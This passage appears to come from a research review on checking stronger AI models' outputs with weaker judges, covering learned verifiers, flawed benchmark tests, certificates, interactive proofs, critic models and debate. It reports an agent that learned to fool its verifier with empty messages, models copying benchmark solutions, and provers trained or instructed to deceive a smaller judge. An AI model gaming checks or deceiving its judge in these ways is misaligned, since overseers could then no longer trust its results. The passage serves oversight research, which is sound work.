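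Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the system on mathematics, programming, function calls and instruction following, with GPT-4.1 supplying the outputs. The largest improvement was on function calls, where the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1. Some of the first attempts scored very low. The scores are consistent with an average of two F1 values, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 60 mathematics problems correctly, so a verifier that rejected every answer would score 38.8 on this measure. On these problems, three of the five models' first attempts scored exactly 38.8.

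The scores after revision are probably too high, because the system wrote, revised and scored its checks on the same labelled outputs, and because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported the best result from a range of settings for α, β and γ. A better test, though still using the same problems, was to run the finished checks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers. GPT-5.4's checks for mathematics held up fairly well, scoring 74.8, against 80.1 on the original answers. Its checks for function calls fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first attempt.

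Some of the learned checks would worry an auditor. The best set for mathematics compares the final answer with a reference answer, which a judge does not have for an unsolved problem. A check for programming fails any program whose text includes "probably" or "maybe". A check for agents that call software functions rejects any final message that contains "unable to find", so it would fail an agent that truthfully said it was unable to find an available hotel.

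Such words may well be common in GPT-4.1's mistakes, which would explain why the checks agree with the labels. But deleting "maybe" from a comment does not make a program correct. An auditor can see this weakness by reading the functions, but not from the F1 score. The auditor should also find out where the functions get their information. In this system, a language model first extracts values such as the final answer, and the Python code then uses them. Even flawless code can give the wrong verdict if the model extracts the wrong value.

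### How Gaia2's designers tested their verifier

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. People designed its verifier, but the way they tested it also suits code written by models. Each task has a reference sequence of actions that change something, such as sending an email, and the verifier tries to match each one to an action by the agent. Code compares exact details, such as the email's identification number, and checks the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges flexible details, such as the wording of a message.

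Froger and colleagues first altered the reference sequences in ways that should either leave them valid or make them invalid, and confirmed that the verifier judged each one correctly. They could repeat these tests quickly whenever they changed the verifier. But they point out that such tests catch only behaviour someone anticipated, and that an altered sequence may look nothing like what a real agent does.

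They therefore also hand-labelled 450 runs by real agents and compared the verifier with a language model that judged whole runs. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, and the model judging alone received the same criteria in its instructions.

| | Full verifier | Language model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts that match the human label | 98% | 72% |
| Accepted runs that were successful | 99% | 53% |
| Successful runs that it accepted | 95% | 83% |

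When the model judged runs on its own, nearly half of those it accepted were failures. Judging from the figures, it accepted roughly a third of all failed runs. Splitting the work between code and a model that answers narrow questions made a large difference, as it did in FormalJudge.

The human labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so the comparison shows only how faithfully the verifier carries out its design, not whether the design is sound. The verifier ignores actions that only read information, to leave agents free to explore, so an agent could open private messages it had no need to see and still pass. The verifier also assumes there is only one right way to change things, so it rejects an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference sequence, even if the user would not mind.

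Froger and colleagues found another fault when they used an early version of the verifier to reward an agent during training. The agent learned to write messages that contained no useful information but that the language model inside the verifier accepted. An extra check on the style of messages stopped this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes faults found during training, on a larger scale. Its developers audited their training tasks beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training. Some tasks had leaked their answers, and others lacked a proper problem statement or necessary files.

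### Checkers that people wrote and reviewed

Human-made tests also have many faults. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to correct problems in an earlier benchmark, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advises developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified. The audit behind this advice covered 138 of the 500 problems. According to Moen (2026), these were the problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Rajan notes that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

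Applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark is risky because of how OpenAI chose the problems. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard, so such tests should be more common among the problems that a good model fails. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% or so of all 500, since the other 362 may have faults too.

A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem look easy, so an audit of hard problems will tend to miss it. Consistent with this, Rajan found that 134 earlier submissions to the benchmark passed, on average, 63.5% of the tasks on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 could get a wrong patch accepted, but only 25.7% of the others. Much of the difference arises because some tasks are too hard for anyone to pass, with a correct patch or a wrong one. An auditor looking for false acceptances should therefore look at tasks that models pass.

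OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which judged about 30% of the benchmark to be broken, started from the whole public set rather than from hard problems. An automated review used models' attempts, task information and failure records to flag likely faults. Many of the faults were again false rejections. But the best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, so at least about a tenth of the tasks must have been both broken and passed. On those tasks, the tests may have checked too little, or the model may have guessed a detail that the instructions left out. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Better tests would not prevent this, because the copied solutions are correct.

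These studies do not show whether people or models write better tests, because none of them had both write tests for the same tasks. The two failure rates are also not comparable. The 59.4% from SWE-bench Verified is a share of problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, in a benchmark that people had already tried to clean up, while the 61.9% for model-written repair tests is a share of individual tests straight from a model.

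Tests still need checking after people have carefully repaired them. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to get a wrong patch past the tests, once without seeing them and once with access to them. It succeeded on 23 tasks. Some of its patches handled only the cases the tests covered. On another 35 tasks, it produced a patch that passed but that Rajan could not show to be right or wrong.

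## Certificates supplied with an output

Testing a program on some inputs doesn't show how it behaves on the others. For some tasks, the producer of an output can fill this gap by attaching a certificate that a short, fixed procedure can check, so the judge has to trust the procedure but not the producer.

### An answer with its evidence

Suppose an organiser wants to seat 40 guests at two tables and keep apart any two who have quarrelled. A program reports that this is impossible. The organiser could confirm it by trying every seating, but there are 2^40 of them, or about a trillion. The program can instead list five quarrels, between Ana and Ben, Ben and Cleo, Cleo and Dev, Dev and Eli, and Eli and Ana. If Ana sits at the first table, Ben has to sit at the second, Cleo at the first, Dev at the second and Eli at the first. That puts Eli with Ana, so no seating works, wherever the other 35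 guests sit.

The guests can be drawn as points in a graph and the quarrels as lines between them. The question is then whether two colours are enough to give every pair of joined points different colours. The five quarrels form an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, and two colours are never enough for such a loop. Every graph that needs more than two colours contains an odd cycle, so a correct program can always find one. When two colours are enough, the colouring is the certificate. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) studies programs of this kind, which return a certificate with every answer.

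The organiser checks the odd cycle by looking up five quarrels in the guest list. A wrong answer cannot pass this check, even if the program is long and full of bugs or its author wants to mislead the organiser. A bug can still stop the program from producing a valid certificate, which leaves the organiser without an answer. The organiser also has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a seating, or trust someone who does. For harder problems, a specialist has to prove that a valid certificate guarantees a correct answer. This has to be done only once, because the proof covers every later answer.

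### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a judge can still check them by asking questions that the producer cannot predict. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks the friend whether he did. She will always know if she can see a difference, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand.

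This is an interactive proof, with the friend as the prover and the man as the verifier. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the two guarantees for a verifier that receives a question and a proposed answer y:

- if y is right, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with probability 1;
- if y is wrong, Pr(verifier accepts y) ≤ s, whatever the prover does.

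The number s limits the chance of false acceptance on every question, even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. A benchmark score gives no such assurance, because a user who knows that a model answers 90% of algebra questions correctly still doesn't know whether it got a particular one right. The 3/n limit for checking code is also weaker, because it covers only the kinds of error that the judge sampled.

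The questions have to be random. *iSMC* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to a tool for checking system designs, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier uses randomness. If the colour-blind man swapped the balls in a pattern his friend could work out, she could answer every question without seeing any difference between them.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof that uses randomness. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes all of NP and probably much more. But Shamir's result assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and a real model may be unable to act as that prover.

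### A person as the verifier

In the classical theory of interactive proofs, the verifier is a program that carries out every check correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) put a person in that role and a language model in the role of prover. Their protocol has a single model defending a single claim, unlike debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers.

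The main example is a conference schedule produced by a model and claimed to have no conflicts. Before the exchange begins, the organiser lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true. Each session has to fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose the organiser draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, and the records put Lee's keynote at 10:00–10:30 and panel at 10:15–10:45. The check then fails, whatever entries the model supplies.

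The organiser rejects the claim at the first failed check. An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes one check. To keep the false-acceptance rate at or below δ, the organiser accepts only once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects if time runs out first. A second target, γ, limits how often the organiser rejects a true claim that an honest model is defending.

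The organiser can also ask the model to explain an odd-looking entry, but the explanation adds nothing to the score, because nothing stops a model from giving a persuasive explanation for a false claim. The random draws don't have this problem, because the model cannot influence which requirement is drawn or what the records contain.

### A weak random check and a strong one

Random checks can still be a poor way to review a schedule. Suppose the schedule violates one of 20 requirements. Each random draw finds the conflict with probability 1/20, so the schedule passes n draws with probability (19/20)ⁿ. This is about 5.1% after 58 draws and 4.8% after 59. The organiser therefore needs 59 random checks to bring false acceptance below 5%. Checking every requirement once takes 20 checks and is certain to find the conflict.

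Avoiding repeated draws would help, but the organiser would still have to check 19 of the 20 requirements to reduce the risk to 5%. Sampling works better when the schedule has more faults. If it violated five requirements instead of one, 11 draws would be enough. But the organiser cannot count on a bad schedule having several faults, and someone who wanted a bad schedule to pass would leave only one.

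The matrix test invented by Rusins Freivalds avoids this problem. A model outputs a matrix C as the product of two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B. The judge picks a column of random zeros and ones, t, multiplies B by t, then multiplies A by the result and checks whether this final column, A(Bt), equals Ct. The two always match if C is correct, and they differ with probability at least one half if C contains even one wrong number.

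Here is a small case, with the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon. Let A be [1 2; 3 4] and B be [2 0; 1 2]. The correct product is [4 4; 10 8], but the model gives [4 4; 10 9]. There are four possible choices of t:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fails |

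The reason is the same for matrices of any size. Let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors, and suppose the entry in row j and column k of D is not zero. Fix every number in t except the k-th. Changing the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the j-th number in Dt by that entry, so the j-th number can be zero for at most one of the two values. At least half of all choices of t therefore reveal the error.

After five rounds with fresh random choices, a wrong product passes with probability at most (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3.1%. After 20 rounds, this bound is below one in a million. The test also saves work on large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while five rounds of the test take 15 million.

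Both examples use random checks, but a single conflict affects only one of the 20 requirements, while a single wrong number in C affects half of the possible choices of t. For most everyday claims, nobody has found a test that spreads errors out in this way. Zhang and colleagues give another schedule, with ten sessions and 100 requirements. An organiser who draws a random requirement in every round and carries out 90% of checks correctly still needs 332 passed checks to reach a 5% limit.

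### When the judge makes mistakes

Mistakes by the judge make both kinds of error more likely. Let c be a lower limit on the chance that the judge carries out a check correctly. A check is sure to expose a false claim only if the judge performs it correctly and the correct check would catch the problem. The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q),

and this figure replaces q in the evidence score.

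Suppose the organiser performs each check of the 20-requirement schedule correctly at least 99% of the time. A schedule with one conflict then passes a check with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 1/20 = 0.9505, so the organiser needs 60 checks instead of 59. Errors have a larger effect on good schedules. Any error might lead the organiser to reject a good schedule, so its chance of passing all 60 checks is guaranteed only to be at least 0.99^60, or about 55%. Reading all 20 requirements once raises that guarantee to 82% and misses a conflict at most 1% of the time.

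Longer reviews thus reduce false acceptance but increase false rejection, and sometimes no length meets the targets for both. In one example, Zhang and colleagues apply Freivalds' test to 20-by-20 matrices, aiming for at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. With the reliability they assume, only five rounds meet both targets. Four rounds allow up to 6.5% false acceptance, and six no longer guarantee at least a 90% chance of accepting a correct product.

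Zhang and colleagues also compare the test with multiplying the matrices in full. Full multiplication would expose any error if the judge made no mistakes, but they assume that the judge may make mistakes up to 6.2% of the time, so this method misses the 5% target. The test's five easier rounds meet that target, which supports the idea that a weak judge may do better with small checks than with one demanding check. But full multiplication also meets both targets when they halve its assumed difficulty, and nobody measured how well people do either task.

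The limit c would also be hard to establish by experiment. It has to hold whatever the model does, including when the model supplies accurate records in a layout that makes mistakes likely. An average success rate from a trial with volunteers would not show that it does.

### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second language model took the judge's place, most of them from *Trust but Verify* (2026). They ran no trial with people. In the simulations, a prover model answered a multiple-choice question and gave supporting claims. The second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. The table shows how often the second model accepted answers that the prover never changed. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is harder, and the simulations used 513 of its questions.

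| Prover | Model acting as judge | Questions | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
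| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA, acceptance was a useful sign of a right answer for the Claude and GPT pairs. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to test hard claims and may challenge only those it partly understands. *Trust but Verify* claims no formal guarantee and likewise cautions that a model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. This caution applies to weak judges, which by definition work near that limit.

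In two further tests, Sonnet was given the correct answer to each GPQA question and had to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6%). When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's sincere mistakes, but they don't show that lies are easier to catch, because the sincere mistakes were on questions Sonnet found hard, while the deception tests also included easy ones.

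None of these figures estimates how reliably people would carry out the protocol. The second model did not run prescribed checks or keep an evidence score, so the protocol's guarantees do not cover its verdicts. The deception tests tried only two strategies, but a limit on false acceptance has to hold for every strategy.

### Training models to give checkable answers

A model that produces right answers may be bad at supplying evidence for them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

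Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first trains to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong ones that convince it. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, so it learns to catch the tricks that fooled the previous one.

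Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and far more of them were right. But the prover still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They also found that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, though this was in a pilot study whose design flaws they acknowledge.

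These results are promising for a weak judge, because training against a small model also helped people. However, the verifier learned from examples, so it is not guaranteed to withstand a new kind of attack. Kirchner and colleagues trained fresh sneaky provers to attack it in three ways. Until the fourth round, two of the three attacks succeeded against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. A verifier ten times larger withstood all three after the initial round, but the researchers stopped each attack after 8,000 training steps. The method also needed the correct answers during training.

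*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a later proposal, tries to remove the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to find right answers. The other, the translator, rewrites those solutions in a form that a verifier can check, but has to keep the original answer. If that answer is wrong, no rewriting should convince a good verifier.

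Amit and colleagues keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. They call a model that can convince such a verifier a Self-Proving Model. Their test case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the numbers −1 and 3 serve as a certificate, because

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

To confirm that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation expressing 6 as a sum of their multiples is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides that sum, so it cannot be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid certificate. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

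A small model was trained in several ways on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. One version learned from examples of accepted certificates. Another was then trained further, using only its own attempts that the verifier accepted. A third learned from certificates that included intermediate steps of the calculation.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers alone | 99.8% | None |
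| Accepted certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted certificates, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted certificates with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

False acceptance is impossible here, so every error is a false rejection. The model trained on bare certificates gave a correct answer without a valid proof on 38.5% of questions. Including the intermediate steps reduced this to 2.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

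The guarantee depends on a person having written the verifier and proved that it works. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts this with its own approach of training the verifier. Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for this one task. Their method also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for a common divisor but does not exist for good medical advice.

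### A valid proof of a different claim

The colour-blind man learns only that his friend can tell the balls apart. If both are red but one has a scratch, she can still answer every question correctly, and he may wrongly conclude that the colours differ. The conference organiser can make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a conflict allows back-to-back sessions, so a schedule can meet every requirement and still leave Lee no time to travel between two buildings.

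A certificate supports the stated claim but cannot show that this was the right claim to ask for. For example, a valid proof that the Keyczar line always returns the right answer does not reveal the timing attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own guarantees, which apply only to the claim as formalised.

Proofs in Lean have the same gap between the formal statement and the intended theorem. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that translates theorems into Lean and proves them. Its simplest example is the theorem that the sum of any two even numbers is even. One language model writes the theorem in Lean, and a program confirms that the Lean text is well formed. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judges whether the Lean text still has the intended meaning. A third model then writes a proof, which Lean checks.

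Lean checks the proof exactly, but a language model judges whether the formal version has the intended meaning, and it can be wrong. If the formal version stated only that *there exist* two even numbers with an even sum, Lean would accept the example of 2 and 2 as a proof. Anyone who can read the formal version would notice the difference, but a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and a small error in any of them can change what the proof establishes.

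OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. A reader still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the theorem in its manuscript.

A judge who cannot read Lean can ask the strong model to apply the formal theorem to particular cases and have Lean check each step. The intended theorem about even numbers, applied to 4 and 6, shows that 10 is even. The version with "there exist" cannot be applied to numbers the judge chooses, and this failure would reveal the mistake. But the judge has to know some results that should follow from the theorem, and they may not know any if the theorem is beyond their understanding.

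## Whether a weaker judge can confirm a flaw once it is shown

A certificate has to support a whole answer, and nobody knows how to write one for most everyday outputs. Evidence against an answer can be much smaller, because one serious flaw is enough to reject the answer. A strong model can therefore act as a critic, looking for flaws in an output and showing them to the judge.

### From noticing a flaw to confirming it

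*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a Python function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function worked out the file's full path and checked whether it started with "/safedir". A critic model objected that users could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name.

The critic had to notice that the check was too loose and describe the problem. It could also have given a witness, a small piece of evidence that shows the flaw, such as the path "/safedir-old/salaries.txt". That file is in a different folder, but its path starts with the letters the check looks for. The judge could then run the function on this path and see whether it opens the file, without having to trust the critic or know anything about attacks on file paths.

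Any of these four steps can fail:

- **Noticing.** Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe a critic that approved a wrong answer to a puzzle about giving sweets to 25 students. It confirmed that 0 + 1 + … + 24 = 300 but did not question how the solution had interpreted the puzzle.
- **Putting it into words.** A model may be able to tell that an answer is probably bad without being able to say what is wrong with it.
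- **Giving a witness.** The path "/safedir/../private/salaries.txt" looks like a good witness, since ".." means "go up one folder". But the function works out the full path first, so it correctly refuses to open this file.
- **Checking the witness.** The judge may make a mistake in the check, or skip it and take the critic's word.

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded, all four succeed for only about 66% (0.9^4) of bad outputs. A judge who relies on the critic would accept the other third.

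### People who read a model's criticisms

McAleese and colleagues built on earlier OpenAI work, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The evidence is in the story itself, which ends with the name "Minecraft Steve".

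In the main experiment, paid labellers wrote down every criticism of a summary they could think of. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by a model, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for those working alone.

The labellers might have adopted false criticisms, so a higher number of criticisms was not necessarily better. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. These writers then checked whether the labellers had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

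| Misleading summaries | Labellers alone | Labellers with model criticisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is the best evidence that the critics helped, because the researchers knew that each of these summaries had a flaw. Even with help, labellers still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but labellers made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

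The labellers also had the expertise the task required, so they were not weak judges in the relevant sense. Anyone who read the text carefully could have found most of the flaws, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not very hard for people. The critic let the labellers read less closely.

### Telling that an answer is bad without saying why

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether models point out all the flaws they can detect. They compared three measurements:

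- **Generator:** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discriminator:** the quality when the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one that seems safer.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model writes two answers and criticises both, someone else decides whether the criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

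Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right. Choosing one of two answers at random also gives 60%, while a perfect choice gives 1 − 0.4^2 = 84%. If choosing with the discriminator gives 78% and choosing with critiques gives 72%, the discriminator–critique gap is six percentage points. A positive gap means the model is better at telling which answer is bad than at giving a reason that holds up.

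| Task | What the criticism has to identify | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the answer violates | Positive |
| Addition of six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and the right answer | Negative |

In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. One condition might be "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". If the model sets g to true and f and a to false, this condition fails, and a judge can confirm it by looking up three values. In the experiment a program did the checking, so the judge's mistakes cannot explain the positive gap. The models had trouble finding the violated condition, even though it would have been easy to check.

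A negative gap is possible because a checker can confirm a criticism, whereas the discriminator has to choose without that confirmation. Suppose a model answers 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629. It may have only low confidence that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, but if it outputs that criticism, the checker will confirm it.

Saunders and colleagues hoped that criticism would catch up with discrimination as models grew, but they found no clear trend. The gap stayed about the same for summaries, may have narrowed on most of the other tasks, and widened on reading comprehension.

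A positive gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes. Its low rating would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't be based on a flaw that a critic could describe or a judge could check.

### Critics trained to find bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to computer code and trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. Training a critic requires people to judge which criticisms are good, and they may be unable to do this when a criticism is obscure. The researchers therefore paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques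 of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. The second reason suggests that a critic can help a weak judge by finding flaws the judge would not have known to look for.

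The researchers also trained discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This is the reverse of the problem with summaries, since the critics described flaws that the discriminator had missed. McAleese and colleagues tentatively conclude that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out a model's full ability to detect an answer's faults.

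In a test on harder problems, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a programming-contest problem. Critiques of both solutions did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics had too little computation to find the bugs, because producing a correct solution at all had taken many attempts. The contractors also couldn't run the code, so even if a critic had supplied an input on which one solution failed, they would have had to work through the program by hand.

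### When criticism helps a weaker model judge

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in a more relevant setting, where a weaker model judges a stronger one. The strong model answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy of the strong model, acting as the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its view. The weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge sees only the answer and its defence.

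The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
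| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable.

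They attribute the split to two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better, or hardly better, than the judge. Second, the judge has to treat the criticism as a claim to check. Once a critic was present, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking and instead summarised what the two sides had said.

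The judge benefits only if the critic is better at checking answers than the judge is. It isn't enough for the strong model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in every pairing, including the two in which the critic didn't help.

This account is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one fails. A good critic paired with a judge who doesn't check would be the more worrying case, because the judge would depend on the critic's honesty.

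It is also unclear how much the judges' own checking contributed. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The high rates of checking suggest that the judges did more than copy, but ideally a judge that checks would catch the critic's mistakes and outscore it.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the first pairing, the judge scored 66.1 when it saw only the answer, 84.6 with one critique and 83.3 after the full debate. A judge as large as the strong model scored 80.1 from the answer alone, so one critique raised the score more than replacing the small judge with a model more than three times its size.

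Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers was 7.3 to 10.0 points lower than under consultancy, and the rate at which they rejected right answers was about the same. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, adding one critique lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 35.0 points for the Qwen judge and 20.5 for Gemini, but raised it by 8.5 for Opus 4.5. The Opus figure is based on only a few dozen wrong answers. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting many right answers, and the critic led it to accept more answers, both right and wrong. When a critic agrees with an answer, it has no witness to offer, so the judge has much less to check.

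### Criticism of good answers

A critic can also talk a judge out of accepting a good answer. Suppose a critic makes eight false objections to a good answer, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly upholding each one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of upholding at least one is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If a program can check a witness for each objection without error, the chance is zero, though checking the false objections still takes time.

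False objections are common. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, and that critiques that caught more bugs also tended to contain more of both. In another experiment, they ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer and the critique, and agreed in only 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The reports were still useful because they uncovered hundreds of errors that people had missed, but a judge who believed every report would have rejected many good answers.

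Human checking reduced the number of false objections. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their final critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques written by people working alone.

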